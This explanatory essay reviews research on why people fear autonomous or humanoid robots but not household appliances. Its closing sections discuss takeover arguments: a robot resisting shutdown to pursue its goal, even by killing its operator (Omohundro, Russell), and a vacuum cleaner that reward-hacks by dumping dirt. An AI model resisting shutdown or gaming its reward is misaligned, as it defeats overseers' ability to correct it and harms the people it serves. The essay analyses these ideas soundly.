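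Autonomy made almost no difference to the first score (2.02 for the more autonomous robot and 2.12 for the other). Felt conflict was higher for the more autonomous robot (4.27 against 3.96), but this difference was no longer statistically significant once Stapels and Eyssel controlled for each student's general comfort with technology.

Students liked the more autonomous version of the VIVA robot better (5.18 against 4.76), trusted it no less, and found its behaviour more socially acceptable. That version welcomed its owner home, while the other waited for its name. Welcoming someone is more polite, so the experiment may have tested politeness as much as autonomy.

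The two descriptions were also too similar to test autonomy well. Students rated the robot described as very autonomous at 4.55 out of 7 for autonomy and the other at 4.18, a *d* of only 0.26. Corion's autonomy rating changed about 12 times as much by the same measure, yet perceived harm rose by just 0.28. If fear grew in proportion to perceived autonomy, the VIVA descriptions would have produced an effect of about 0.02, which is far too small to detect with 163 students.

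The students' lists of thoughts are more informative. Of 576 negative entries, 143 were about privacy and data security and 81 were about losing their own autonomy, for example by depending on the robot. Only 22 were classed as "realistic threat", including "Danger of becoming autonomous". This mix of worries is similar to that for smart products in general, even though VIVA has a face and moves around by itself. Still, only 43 of the 163 students wanted to live with the robot, and its level of autonomy made no difference to their answer.

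### Virtual characters that talk by themselves

In *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind*, Stein and Ohler (2017) held a machine's appearance constant. They used virtual reality headsets to show 92 people the same recorded scene of two digital characters having a friendly, emotional conversation. They told some viewers that humans controlled the characters and others that a computer did. They also varied whether the characters were supposedly following a script or acting on their own.

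Viewers found the scene eeriest when they believed the characters were autonomous artificial intelligences. They rated these characters no more or less human-like or attractive than the others, so looks cannot explain the result. According to Digital Trends' *Uncanny Valley of the mind* (2017), some of the students felt strong discomfort as the characters moved closer to them.

Spontaneous empathy made characters seem eerier than scripted empathy did when a computer supposedly controlled them, but less eerie when a human supposedly did, so spontaneity alone was not what bothered people. Stein and Ohler think the cause was a computer's apparent grasp of emotions, which people like to regard as distinctively human. This is a form of identity threat. A washing machine that chooses its own spin speed doesn't pose it, because people don't regard that ability as part of what makes them human.

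Stein also saw a link with control. He told Digital Trends that when machines take over something distinctively human, people feel they have lost some of their superiority and may wonder, "What if the machine doesn't feel like obeying me?" The experiment did not test this suggestion, because the characters only talked to each other and nobody gave them an order.

Liebold, Ohler and Stein (2019) later examined control more directly in *Stay back, clever thing!* They invited 125 people to meet a virtual character that the participants believed was a fully autonomous system for assessing personality. They distinguished a nearby threat to physical safety from a more distant one to human uniqueness, much like the realistic and identity threats in the robot videos. Their path analysis used linked equations to estimate how well one measure predicts the next. People's sense of control over the situation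 and their views on human uniqueness both predicted how threatened they felt. Those who felt more threatened had a stronger aversion to the system.

If feeling in control makes people feel less threatened, that would help explain why they are calm about household machines, which they can unplug or pick up. But the evidence is only correlational. Liebold and colleagues told every participant that the system was autonomous, so their results cannot show whether a less autonomous one would have been less threatening. Many people would also feel uneasy having their personality assessed by anyone, human or machine.

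### Autonomy or disobedience

The researchers all used the word "autonomous", or something close to it, for machines with very different powers:

| Experiment | What the more autonomous machine could do | How people reacted to it |
|---|---|---|
| Złotowski and colleagues | Disregard human commands | More realistic and identity threat, and more opposition to research |
| Pauketat and colleagues | Turn itself on and change its own goal | Slightly more perceived harm, more moral concern, no clear change in support for bans |
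| Stein and Ohler | Hold an emotional conversation without a script | More eeriness |
| Stapels and Eyssel | Suggest activities, move around and recharge unprompted | More liking, and perhaps more mixed feelings |

A washing machine has a high degree of only one of the four components of autonomy, independence from an operator. The robots in the videos differed in resistance to correction, and the two versions of Corion differed in who set the goal. Corion also came close to resisting correction, because it could turn itself back on at any time after being switched off. A washing machine with a delayed start and a robot vacuum cleaner with a schedule also switch on while nobody is there, but only at a time a person has chosen.

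VIVA is the machine in the table most like an appliance, since it asks before playing music and never refuses an order. It is also the only one that people clearly liked more when it was more autonomous. People may therefore object to disobedience and self-chosen goals more than to independence. This is tentative, because the experiments also differed in their participants, their questions and how much they varied autonomy.

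In the robot videos experiment, one group was told that the robots could disregard commands and the other that they could only obey. Without a third group that was told nothing about obedience, it is unclear whether the first description alarmed people or the second reassured them. If the effect came mostly from reassurance, people may normally be somewhat suspicious of robots and relax when they hear that a robot must obey, which owners of washing machines presumably take for granted about their machines.

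People do not always mind a robot's disobedience either. Schermerhorn and Scheutz (2009), in *Dynamic Robot Autonomy*, had people work on a team with a robot that sometimes made its own decisions. When these decisions served the team's goals, people accepted them and even overlooked disobedience. They also found the autonomous robot easier to interact with and saw it more as a team member.

Gombolay (2014) found that workers preferred to let a robot allocate tasks, contrary to the expectation that they would be happiest sharing that job with it. They apparently cared more about belonging to an efficient team than about having a say in the schedule. The workers chose to give a machine authority over their work, which sounds more like a takeover than anything a vacuum cleaner does. However, the robot was working toward the same result as they were, and Gombolay found that it was better at the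 task. People may therefore fear disobedience mainly when they suspect that the machine's goals conflict with their own.

Grundke reached a compatible conclusion in a doctoral dissertation on machines that seem to have minds. People seem willing to tolerate some aversion to a machine as long as it is clearly useful and not completely autonomous.

One could object that disobedience is part of what autonomy means. Pauketat and colleagues provide some support for this view. Before their main experiments, they asked 100 people to rank the capacities they associated with autonomy, and the core ones included free will, independence from others and changing one's own goals. ISO's definition, by contrast, requires only that a machine perform its intended tasks using its sensors and without human intervention.

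"Autonomy" can mean having a will of one's own or working without supervision. The experiments show a modest wariness of machines that are autonomous in the first sense, but a washing machine has no will of its own, so people's calm about it needs no special explanation. It does work without supervision, but the experiments hardly tested how people react to that. Anderson's comparison between robots and washing machines seems puzzling partly because it uses both meanings. The word "autonomous" might therefore worry people who would be happy with the machine it describes. Researchers could test this by showing people the same robot vacuum cleaner and calling it "autonomous" for half of them and "automatic" for the rest.

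### The missing experiment

To find out whether autonomy itself frightens people, researchers would need to give the same autonomy to an appliance and a humanoid robot. No published experiment seems to have done this, though several have come close.

Rijsdijk and Hultink found that autonomy made appliances seem riskier, even though none of them disobeyed anyone. This suggests that independence can cause some concern, but the study did not include a humanoid for comparison. Yang and colleagues used only one household robot and asked about people's sense of control, not fear.

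In *I saw it on YouTube*, Kuster collected 160 people's responses to four videos of Boston Dynamics' robots and one of a Roomba. The machines differed in size, strength, speed and purpose as well as shape, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of autonomy.

The closest attempt to test this is *Is it the best for barista robots to serve like humans?*, an experiment in which 402 people judged robots that serve coffee. According to *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on uncanny machines and trust, the experiment compared a mechanical robot, a humanoid and a lifelike android, each either doing limited tasks under human supervision or working fully autonomously.

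People were most willing to use the autonomous humanoid, and less willing to use the same humanoid under supervision. The mechanical robot was more appealing when it had little autonomy. The android was the least popular whether or not it was autonomous. The effect of autonomy therefore depended on the robot's body, but the result for the humanoid was contrary to what the Frankenstein complex would suggest. However, the experiment measured willingness to use the robots rather than fear of them, and a customer may refuse a robot's coffee because they expect it to taste bad. A café robot is also less familiar than a washing machine and less private than anything in the home.

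A better experiment could use a laundry machine in two forms, a plain box and a humanoid, with three kinds of behaviour:

1. A person directs every step, and the machine always stops when told to.
2. The machine does the whole job by itself, and it always stops when told to.
3. The machine does the whole job by itself, but it may carry on after someone tells it to stop.

This makes six versions, and each participant would see only one. The difference between the first two behaviours would show the effect of independence, and the difference between the last two would show the effect of disobedience. The possible explanations predict different results:

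| If people mainly fear | Plain box | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Fear rises as soon as the machine works alone | The same |
| Disobedience | Fear rises only when the machine may ignore "stop" | The same |
| The human form | Little fear of any version | Fear of every version, even when a person directs each step |
| Independence in a human-like body | Little fear while the machine obeys | Fear rises as soon as the machine works alone |

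The experiment would need thousands of participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* = 0.28 between two groups at the usual significance level, researchers need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.28² = 200 people in each group. Testing whether autonomy has an effect of that size in the humanoid but none in the box means comparing two differences, which doubles the number to 400 per group, or 2,400 people across all six groups. If the true effect were only 0.11, as in Pauketat and colleagues' last experiment, they would need more than 15,000.

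People's beliefs about what the machine can do would be the hardest thing to hold constant. A humanoid has hands and legs, so participants may assume it could pick up a knife or leave the house, even if the description says it can only wash clothes. The researchers should therefore ask participants what else they think the machine might do. If the humanoid is more frightening only to people who think it can do more, its shape matters mainly because it suggests those extra abilities.

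The questions should also be about the machine itself and should separate realistic threat, identity threat and ordinary doubts about the washing. Researchers could also build working versions and observe whether participants leave the machine running while they sleep. Some Roomba owners already sleep while theirs moves around the house by itself, and it would be useful to know whether they would do the same with a humanoid that only folds towels.

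## What else makes a household machine seem harmless?

A washing machine shows no sign of having feelings. It does one job that everybody understands, most people have known it since childhood, and hardly anyone calls it a robot. People also tend to accept the kinds of risk it poses. Any of these could help explain why people are calm about it. The experiments most strongly support the first explanation, that people are calm because they see no feelings in the machine. The evidence for the others is thinner, partly because the robots people fear usually differ from washing machines in all these ways at once.

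### A human shape and an apparent mind

Psychologists use the term "mind perception" for how much people credit something with thinking, planning and feeling. Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, distinguished agency (the capacity to plan and act) from experience (the capacity to feel and sense). They proposed that human-like robots unnerve people because their faces suggest experience, which people assume no machine can have.

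In a test of this idea, people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, watched a 12-second video of Kaspar, a robot with a lifelike face. Some saw the face, and others saw only the wiring at the back. On a scale from 1 to 5, unease averaged 1.77 for the face and 1.32 for the wiring, so even the face disturbed people only slightly. Viewers who saw the face credited the robot with more feeling, but no more agency, than those who saw the wiring.

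A second experiment took the body away. Gray and Wegner gave 45 people one of three descriptions of an imaginary supercomputer:

| What the computer could do | Average unease, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Work like a normal computer, but with much more power | 1.22 |
| Plan ahead, control itself and act independently | 1.36 |
| Feel hunger, fear and other emotions | 3.27 |

If this is right, a washing machine could plan its own cycles for a week without unsettling anyone, but it would become disturbing if its owner believed it felt dread. Gray and Wegner thought people are calm about agency in machines partly because they are used to it.

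The result for feeling is very clear, but the result for agency is less so. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The difference between 1.22 and 1.36 gives a *d* of about 0.43, which is larger than the effect of autonomy on perceived harm in any of the Corion experiments. Gray and Wegner would have needed about 84 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

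Grundke, Appel and Stein (2024) used much larger samples in *Aversion against machines with complex mental abilities*. They described a robot, Ellix, either as a simple tool or as a machine that could think and feel. On a scale from 1 to 7, 391 German speakers rated the thinking and feeling robot at 3.38 for eeriness and the tool at 1.91 (*d* = 0.98). Among 617 Americans, the ratings were 3.78 and 2.40 (*d* = 0.74).

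These effects are large, but Grundke and colleagues varied thinking and feeling together, so the results don't show which one mattered. Obedience may have mattered too. In a question checking that participants had read carefully, the correct description of the tool was a robot that "solely follows" human instructions, while the other robot could "act and feel independently". Some of the eeriness may therefore come from the dislike of disobedience that the autonomy experiments suggest.

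Human shape may also worry people for a reason unrelated to feelings. Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten argued in *Blurring human-machine distinctions* that people want their group to be distinct from others, and that a robot which could pass for a person blurs the boundary. They showed each of 182 Italians photographs of one robot, which was either mechanical (such as a snake-like machine or a wheeled vehicle), a humanoid with visible machinery, or an android that closely copied a human body. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much damage the robot might do to people and their identity. In a second study, they showed all three types to 51 psychology students.

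| Type of robot | Perceived damage, first study | Perceived damage, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | 2.19 | 2.78 |
| Humanoid | 2.62 | 3.08 |
| Android | 3.23 | 4.16 |

Androids caused the most concern in both studies. The gap between humanoids and mechanical robots was small (*d* of roughly 0.33 in the first study and 0.25 in the second) and not quite statistically significant in the first (*p* = 0.08). Most robots that companies propose for housework look more like these humanoids than like androids, so their shape alone may add only a little to people's worries.

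How human a robot looked, rather than how much it seemed to feel, accounted for the differences in perceived damage. This does not necessarily contradict Gray and Wegner, who asked how uneasy people felt, not what the robot might do to humanity. Ferrari and colleagues also measured human appearance partly with the statement "I think the robot looks too much like a human". Agreeing with that is already a complaint, so it is not surprising that people who agreed also tended to have other complaints.

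*The Psychology of Robots and Artificial Intelligence* describes machines as "agents of replacement", which people build to take over work from humans or animals. Its early examples include machines for washing dishes and clothes. Gray, Yam and colleagues think people are unsure whether to treat agents of replacement as things or as stand-ins for people, especially when a machine is somewhat human-like but clearly not human. A washing machine took over a great deal of human labour but doesn't resemble the people who used to do it, so people have little reason to doubt that it is a thing.

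But human features can also make people like a machine more. In a laboratory experiment at a German university, 172 students watched a robot vacuum cleaner clear bark mulch from a table. The robot was called either KX903 or Bob, and some students saw Bob in a cover that made it look more human. Among the 136 students with no experience of robot vacuum cleaners, average liking was 2.46 out of 7 for KX903 and 3.20 for Bob in the cover. The name Bob alone made no clear difference.

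The cover did not have this effect on the 36 students who already knew such machines. They liked KX903 more than Bob in the cover (3.48 against 2.72), but only five of them saw KX903, so the difference could be due to chance. The experiment shows that a few human touches can be charming. But a vacuum cleaner in a cover is still obviously a vacuum cleaner, so people could still be uneasy about a machine that seems truly human.

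Human features can put owners off by making them feel guilty rather than afraid. In *Robots Save Us Time*, Whillans, de Bellis and colleagues (2020) drew on research with more than 5,000 respondents and reported that owners of autonomous products were happier and less stressed than other people, but that they were less happy when the products reminded them of humans. Some felt guilty about giving their dirty work to a machine with a human voice, face or name. The lower happiness fits poorly with the greater satisfaction of Roomba owners who had named their robots.

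### A clear and narrow purpose

A narrow purpose makes a machine easier to predict. Someone who hears a washing machine start knows roughly what it will do for the next hour, and that it won't handle anything dangerous, such as a kitchen knife. A general-purpose robot is much harder to predict. If predictability makes machines seem harmless, people should be more relaxed about a humanoid that can only fold towels than about an identical-looking one that can do anything around the house.

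The best evidence about appliances is Rijsdijk and Hultink's finding that products with more functions seem riskier. *Robots in the City* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a little evidence about robots. The researchers made pictures of Seoul streets with no robot, a wheeled delivery robot or a humanoid, and asked 25 people which picture in each pair looked safer.

| Choice between two pictures | By day | At night | Overall |
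|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the delivery robot over no robot | 51% | 68% | 59% |
| Chose the humanoid over no robot | 19% | 37% | 28% |
| Chose the humanoid over the delivery robot | – | – | 24% |

People were much more comfortable with the delivery robot, whose job is easy to guess from its appearance, than with the humanoid. Of the fifteen who explained what had mattered to them, only one, a woman in her thirties, said she felt uneasy because the humanoid's purpose and role were hard to know. Others thought the humanoid was unfamiliar, might malfunction or would be scary to meet at night. One man had seen a video of a humanoid thrashing about after a fall.

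Jang and colleagues had also told everyone what both robots were for. The humanoid patrolled the street for security and helped pedestrians who had trouble getting around. The woman who found its purpose unclear had read this, so a stated purpose may not reassure people if the machine looks capable of much more. But the purpose seems to have mattered to others. Several said a robot made a dark street feel safer, and people chose the humanoid almost twice as often at night as by day.

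Most of the study's data came from two AI models, each answering as 500 imaginary people. The models chose the humanoid over the delivery robot in only about 5% of trials, far less often than real people, so they are a poor substitute for a larger human sample. The two robots differed in size and shape as well as purpose.

A clear purpose cannot be enough to make a machine seem harmless, because weapons such as land mines have one. It doesn't seem necessary either, since personal computers can run almost any program and yet sit in millions of homes without causing much alarm. Perhaps a broad purpose worries people mainly when the machine also has a body that could hurt them.

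### Familiarity

People may be calm about washing machines simply because they have lived with them for so long. Each uneventful wash gives them a little more reason to expect the next to be uneventful, and eventually they stop thinking about it. If so, fear of any machine should fade as people gain experience with it, even if the machine stays the same.

Lifts are a popular historical example. Passengers could operate some lifts with push buttons by about 1900, but many large buildings kept operators until after the Second World War. Today, hardly anyone minds using a lift without an operator. In the usual telling, such lifts frightened early passengers until manufacturers won them over with advertisements, recorded voices, emergency telephones and stop buttons.

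It is well established that automatic lifts replaced those run by operators, but not that passengers were afraid of them at first. That story comes largely from later retellings, and no survey from the period seems to have measured how passengers felt. Building owners also had practical reasons to keep operators, who lined the lift up with each floor, worked the doors and helped to coordinate several lifts in busy buildings. Automatic controls gradually took over these tasks. In 1945, a strike by New York's lift operators and other building workers gave owners another reason to automate, regardless of how passengers felt.

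Even if many passengers were afraid, the lifts improved while people were getting used to them. A passenger in 1960 had more experience than one in 1910, but also better controls and perhaps a telephone for calling help. The example shows that people can come to accept a machine that carries them up a tall building by itself, but not how much of the change was due to familiarity.

Differences between individuals give more direct evidence. Grundke and colleagues measured technology affinity, meaning how much people like to explore technical systems. In the German-speaking sample, the thinking and feeling robot was 2.00 points eerier than the tool for people with low affinity, but only 0.97 points eerier for people with high affinity. In the American sample, the differences were 1.67 and 1.00 points. People who enjoy technology probably have more experience of it, but they may also have been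 less fearful to begin with.

Meeting a robot may also be less unpleasant than seeing a picture of one. Ferrari and colleagues mention earlier research in which 24 people interacted with an android, and 45 of their 70 comments included some positive feeling. The research did not compare them with people who had only seen photographs. Meeting a famous android for the first time is also a novelty, which is nearly the opposite of familiarity.

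Familiarity does not seem to fully explain why household machines appear harmless. In the surveys, Europeans' attitudes to robots seem to have worsened as robots became more common, and Americans were wary of AI although many used chatbots. Only 10% of Americans owned a robot vacuum cleaner in March 2020, according to Whillans and colleagues, so most had no experience of living with one. Even so, there is little sign that they found the machines frightening.

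Familiarity with similar machines might also make a household machine seem harmless. Someone who has never owned a robot vacuum cleaner has probably owned an ordinary one, and can see the robot as a small change to it. A household humanoid has no such predecessor. The most similar machines people know well are the robots in films, which often kill people.

### Why a working robot loses its name

Anderson told the CES panel that "a vacuum is a vacuum not robot". His remark suggests that people name a machine after its job once it does that job well, and keep "robot" for machines still experimental or imaginary. Computer scientists call a similar pattern the AI effect, in which people tend to stop thinking of a program as artificial intelligence once it can reliably find a driving route or read handwriting.

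This could make robots seem frightening as a group without any change in the machines. Suppose people call ten machines robots, and on a fear scale from 0 to 10, two score 8 and eight score 2. The average is 3.2. If people then start calling six of the harmless machines by the names of their jobs, only four "robots" are left, and their average is 5. The numbers are invented, but the reputation of robots could get worse in this way as more of them turned out to be harmless.

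Ferrari and colleagues' results fit Wilson's remark that most people picture a robot as a metal person. Their participants rated how much each type looked like a robot, again from 1 to 7. Humanoids scored 6.23, mechanical robots 5.07 and androids 2.99. Participants thought machines with a head and two arms looked more like robots than the mechanical robots did, even though that last group included a four-legged machine that worked at the damaged Fukushima nuclear plant.

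People may change which skills they consider typically human in a similar way. Ferrari and colleagues cite Kaplan's observation that once robots can play chess, people no longer think of chess as a typically human skill. If people regularly adjust like this, each new robot ability should threaten their identity only for a while.

However, there is little evidence that names make people afraid or calm. The robot vacuum cleaner has "robot" in its name in both German and English, and people like it. Grundke and colleagues used the word "robot" in both of their descriptions, and the word alone did not disturb the German speakers much. They rated the robot described as a tool only 1.91 on average for eeriness, close to the bottom of the scale.

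People may stop calling a machine a robot because they no longer find it strange, rather than the other way around. Anderson's remark fits both explanations, so the naming effect is more convincing as a warning about surveys than as an explanation of people's feelings. A survey question about "robots" leaves out many of the machines that people have already accepted.

### Dread and the unknown

Some risks worry people far more than the number of deaths would suggest. In the 1970s, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein began to study why. They and their colleagues asked people to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine qualities, including how new each risk was, whether people chose to take it, and how much they could control it.

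The ratings fell into two main groups, dread and the unknown. A risk scores high on dread if it seems uncontrollable, fatal, likely to kill many people at once, and instinctively frightening. It scores high on the unknown factor if it seems new, slow to cause harm, hard to observe, or poorly understood by scientists or by the people exposed to it. A washing machine should score low on both. Its owner chose it and can switch it off, its usual faults are well known, and people don't expect it to kill many people at once.

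In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the original study with 83 Americans recruited online in 2013. Some participants rated only the risks to society, meaning the risk of death, and others rated only the benefits. They gave the lowest item on their list a score of 10 and gave 20 to an item that seemed twice as risky or beneficial.

| Activity or technology | Perceived risk | Perceived benefit |
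|---|---|---|
| Home appliances | 19 | 42 |
| Bicycles | 20 | 36 |
| Power mowers | 30 | 27 |
| Commercial aviation | 34 | 51 |
| Motor vehicles | 50 | 60 |
| Nuclear power | 64 | 58 |
| Handguns | 77 | 26 |

Home appliances had the fourth-lowest risk of the 30 items, and the average rating was about 30. Participants who had rated the risks said motor vehicles would have to be about eight times safer to be acceptable, but they would have accepted slightly more risk from home appliances. Familiarity cannot explain that difference, because cars are at least as familiar as washing machines.

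Lay people in the early surveys also considered home appliances relatively safe. Experts seem to have ranked them as somewhat riskier, but the evidence is indirect. A classroom worksheet from Fermilab, an American physics laboratory, is based on a table that Slovic published in 1987. It leaves the ranks blank but lists the activities in what looks like the experts' order, with home appliances 22nd. In the 2013 replication, appliances came 27th. If the worksheet does follow the experts' order, they still placed appliances in the safer half of the list.

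Experts and lay people probably meant different things by risk. The experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the number of deaths per year, while the correlations for three lay groups were between 0.50 and 0.62. A machine that occasionally kills one person at home can add to the number of deaths without causing much dread. The experts also thought that scientists understood the risks of some items, including home appliances, much better than users did.

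A feeling of control may contribute to this calm. In a 1985 article, *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, Slovic warned that most people think they are safer than others when using appliances and power tools. Although they cannot all be right, this belief would help explain why an owner can hear about someone else's accident and keep using the same model.

The two factors also explain why a machine takeover is a powerful idea. Nobody would choose it or be able to control it, it could kill a great many people, and it would be new and poorly understood. People may react strongly to it even if they think it is unlikely. Nuclear power had several of these features and received the second-highest risk rating of the seven items in the table.

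Commercial aviation fits the theory less well. A crash can kill hundreds of passengers, who can do nothing to prevent it, but people rated flying as only slightly riskier than average and much less risky than driving. Microwave ovens also fit poorly in the 1980s. People thought the ovens' risks were little understood but bought them anyway, probably because the choice was their own. A machine can evidently score high on one of the two factors without frightening people.

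Neither survey asked about robots, and in the 1970s the broad category "home appliances" contained almost nothing that moved around by itself. The rankings show that people consider appliances safe, but not that they would feel the same about one with arms.

### One chore, two bodies

The appliance maker LG showed a robot called CLOiD at CES in January 2026. It has a head, a body and two arms with five-fingered hands, on a wheeled base. LG demonstrated it doing laundry, including starting a wash and folding clothes, and handling food in a kitchen. The washing machine still washes the clothes, so CLOiD takes over the part of the chore that people still do.

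In some ways, the washing machine is the more alarming of the two. It heats water and spins a heavy drum at high speed, while CLOiD picks up towels. But the washing machine keeps its moving parts behind a locked door, and CLOiD moves its arms in the same space as the family. All five explanations predict that people will be warier of CLOiD, for different reasons:

| Explanation | Washing machine | CLOiD | A change that would test the explanation |
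|---|---|---|---|
| Body and apparent mind | A box with no sign of feeling | A head, arms and a voice | Replace the head with a plain sensor |
| Purpose | Washes clothes | Handles laundry, food and other objects | Build a version that can only do laundry |
| Familiarity | Most people grew up with one | Almost nobody has lived with one | Question the same household again after a year |
| Name | Named after its job | Sold as a home robot | Call it a "laundry loader" for half the participants |
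| Kind of risk | Stays in place, with well-known faults | Moves around people, with faults that are hard to foresee | Add a large stop button that anyone can reach |

A preference for the washing machine would not by itself show which explanation is right. The changes in the last column would help, although some affect more than one row. For example, a version of CLOiD that can only do laundry has a narrower purpose, but it is also less able to hurt anyone.

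Existing experiments separate a few of the explanations. Gray and Wegner's supercomputer had no human shape, so a machine that seems to feel can disturb people even if it has no human-like body. Grundke and colleagues called both machines robots, so that word cannot explain the large difference in eeriness. Ferrari and colleagues' results suggest that a very human appearance adds a separate worry, though this is less certain because it depends on a statistical analysis of people's ratings.

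Purpose, familiarity and perceived risk are much harder to tell apart. A humanoid in the home is new, can do many things and might fail in ways that nobody expects. Newness is also one of the nine qualities in the risk surveys, so the unknown factor partly covers familiarity. Jang and colleagues' delivery robot and humanoid differed in all these respects, and respondents mentioned most of them in their comments.

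The experiments also measured different reactions. Eeriness, the risk of death and the apparent safety of a street are different from a fear that machines will take control. Ferrari and colleagues came closest to asking about that fear, since one of their four questions about damage was whether the robot "will soon control humans". They report similar patterns of answers to all four, which suggests that people associated even this danger most with the most human-looking robots. The photographs gave participants no information about what any of the robots could do.

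## Does a machine that could take over differ in kind from a washing machine?

How people feel about a machine doesn't show what it is able to do. A washing machine and a machine that could take over might differ only in degree, or the dangerous one might have some property that the washing machine lacks altogether. There are three main answers:

- **Continuity:** every machine pursues goals that people set, so the ones people fear are merely more noticeable.
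- **Difference in kind:** a dangerous machine has a model of its operator, a wide range of actions and something to gain from avoiding correction. A washing machine has none of these.
- **Threshold:** machines differ only in degree, but at some point a gradual increase in their abilities produces new behaviour.

### Thermostats with beliefs

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", made a famous case for continuity between simple and advanced machines in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), arguing that even a thermostat can have beliefs. The thermostat in his example turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold and off when it is a degree too warm. He credited it with three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or about right, and one goal, to get it about right. In his account, it has no beliefs about the weather, whether the heat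 is on, or its own beliefs.

McCarthy thought such descriptions were legitimate if they conveyed the same information about a machine as about a person, and useful if they helped someone predict or repair it. He admitted nobody needs them to understand a thermostat, and said he was partly being provocative. They are more useful for complicated programs. If a shared computer won't run someone's job, a technician can ask whether the system "believes" that person's quota has run out, without knowing much about the code.

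We can predict how something will behave by working out what it ought to believe and want, then expecting it to act accordingly. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. It works well for people and chess programs, and to some extent for thermostats. Dennett held that having beliefs amounts to being reliably predictable in this way, so there is no point between the thermostat and the human being where real beliefs suddenly appear.

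Arthur Samuel, who wrote a program at IBM that learned to play checkers, found it reassuring that advanced machines do not differ in kind from simpler ones. In 1960, replying to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warnings about automation, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by the programmer's rules.

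These arguments make a serious case that an AI agent does not differ in kind from a washing machine. Washing machines, chess programs and AI agents all turn inputs into actions by a physical process, and people gave each of them its initial purpose. If the AI agent has no will of its own, any extra alarm about it might come from how much it stands out, for example because it talks.

Others thought McCarthy had stretched the word "belief" too far. The philosopher John Searle called McCarthy's claim about thermostats his favourite exaggeration on behalf of computers, in a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024). Jonathan Bennett made a more precise objection in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many signals, and no single chemical explanation covers them all. Saying that the animal wants food unites these facts. A simple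 thermostat does one thing by one mechanism, so describing the mechanism leaves nothing for its "goal" to explain.

Bennett's distinction also matters for safety. Blocking a machine's only way of reaching its goal stops it, but a machine with many ways may find another.

McCarthy gave an example of this from his own house, where a valve had stuck and the upstairs rooms overheated. The controller kept trying to shut off the hot water but couldn't detect that it had failed. McCarthy wanted a system that would detect whether its actions had worked and adapt when they hadn't. That ability would be useful for dealing with a stuck valve, but much less welcome if the system used it to get around a person trying to turn it off.

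Samuel's mention of subsidiary intentions also allows for more trouble than he suggested, because nobody needs to program a machine to stay on if another task requires it to.

### Machines with a reason to stay on

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the belief that people can always interfere with a machine because they made it. The Victorian writer Samuel Butler had predicted that machines might come to control humanity. To those who dismissed this prediction, Wiener replied that the machines of Butler's day had only power, whereas newer ones also had "a certain degree of thinking and communication". Checkers programs could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

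Wiener worried mainly about speed. A fast machine can finish its work before anyone understands what it is doing, just as a car can hit a wall before its driver has time to react. An off switch is little help to someone who doesn't know when to press it. Wiener imagined a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible, whose owner goes bankrupt before anyone realises that production should have stopped six months earlier.

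The bottle factory needs no intelligence and no model of its owner, so it illustrates a bad instruction rather than a new kind of machine. Wiener came closer to describing a difference in kind when he compared machines with slaves. Owners want a slave to be both clever and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He thought clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters. To do that, a slave would have to understand what his master wanted and how he would react, whereas a washing machine has no representation of its owner.

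The AI researcher Steve Omohundro later explained why a machine with a harmless goal might still resist its owner. A robot whose goal is to play good chess can't play while it is switched off, so it should try to stay on (Omohundro, 2016, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*).

In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), Omohundro wrote that roboticists often reassure nervous onlookers by saying, "We can always unplug it!" He answered that if a roboticist keeps trying to unplug a chess-playing robot, the robot's best plan may be to kill the roboticist, because nothing in its goal counts against murder. In an earlier talk, published as Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he said that a chess robot would resist being turned off unless its designers were very careful.

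The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the same point about a robot that fetches coffee: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (cited in Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016, *The Off-Switch Game*). The robot can work out that it has to stay on to finish its job, even without a survival instinct or a fear of death. That ability is what separates it from a washing machine, since fetching coffee is about as modest a goal as washing clothes.

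Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the set of possibilities it searches. Those possibilities are board positions, which don't include a person pulling out the plug. More computing power would make the program better at chess but wouldn't give it a plan for dealing with that person.

This holds for ordinary chess programs, and even more clearly for washing machines, whose rules produce settings such as a wash time. It holds much less well for an AI agent that can write code and send messages, because the actions it chooses among are events in the world. Whether Omohundro's argument applies to a machine therefore depends on what the machine can represent and do.

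### A vacuum cleaner rewarded by the gram

Russell and Peter Norvig, in their textbook on artificial intelligence, imagine a vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for the amount of dirt it picks up. Its best strategy is to pick up the dirt, dump it on the floor and pick it up again.

Suppose a room contains 50 grams of dirt and the machine collects 2 grams a minute, earning a point for each gram. Emptying its bin onto the floor takes one minute. A machine that never does this cleans the room in 25 minutes, scores 50 points and has nothing left to do for the rest of a two-hour session.

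A machine that dumps the dirt it collects can collect and dump four times in 4 × (25 + 1) = 104 minutes, which earns 200 points. In the remaining 16 minutes it collects another 32 grams, for a total of 232 points. It scores more than four times as much as the machine that doesn't dump dirt and leaves 18 grams on the floor.

Russell and Norvig would fix this by rewarding the result that people want. If the machine instead loses a point for each gram of dirt on the floor at the end of the session, a machine that doesn't dump dirt scores 0 and one that does scores −18, so dumping no longer raises the score.

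The example supports, in one respect, the view that a machine that could take over does not differ in kind from a washing machine, because the dumping machine does exactly what its designers rewarded. It has no will of its own, as Samuel would have insisted. But it can still spoil the floor, so lacking a will does not make a machine harmless.

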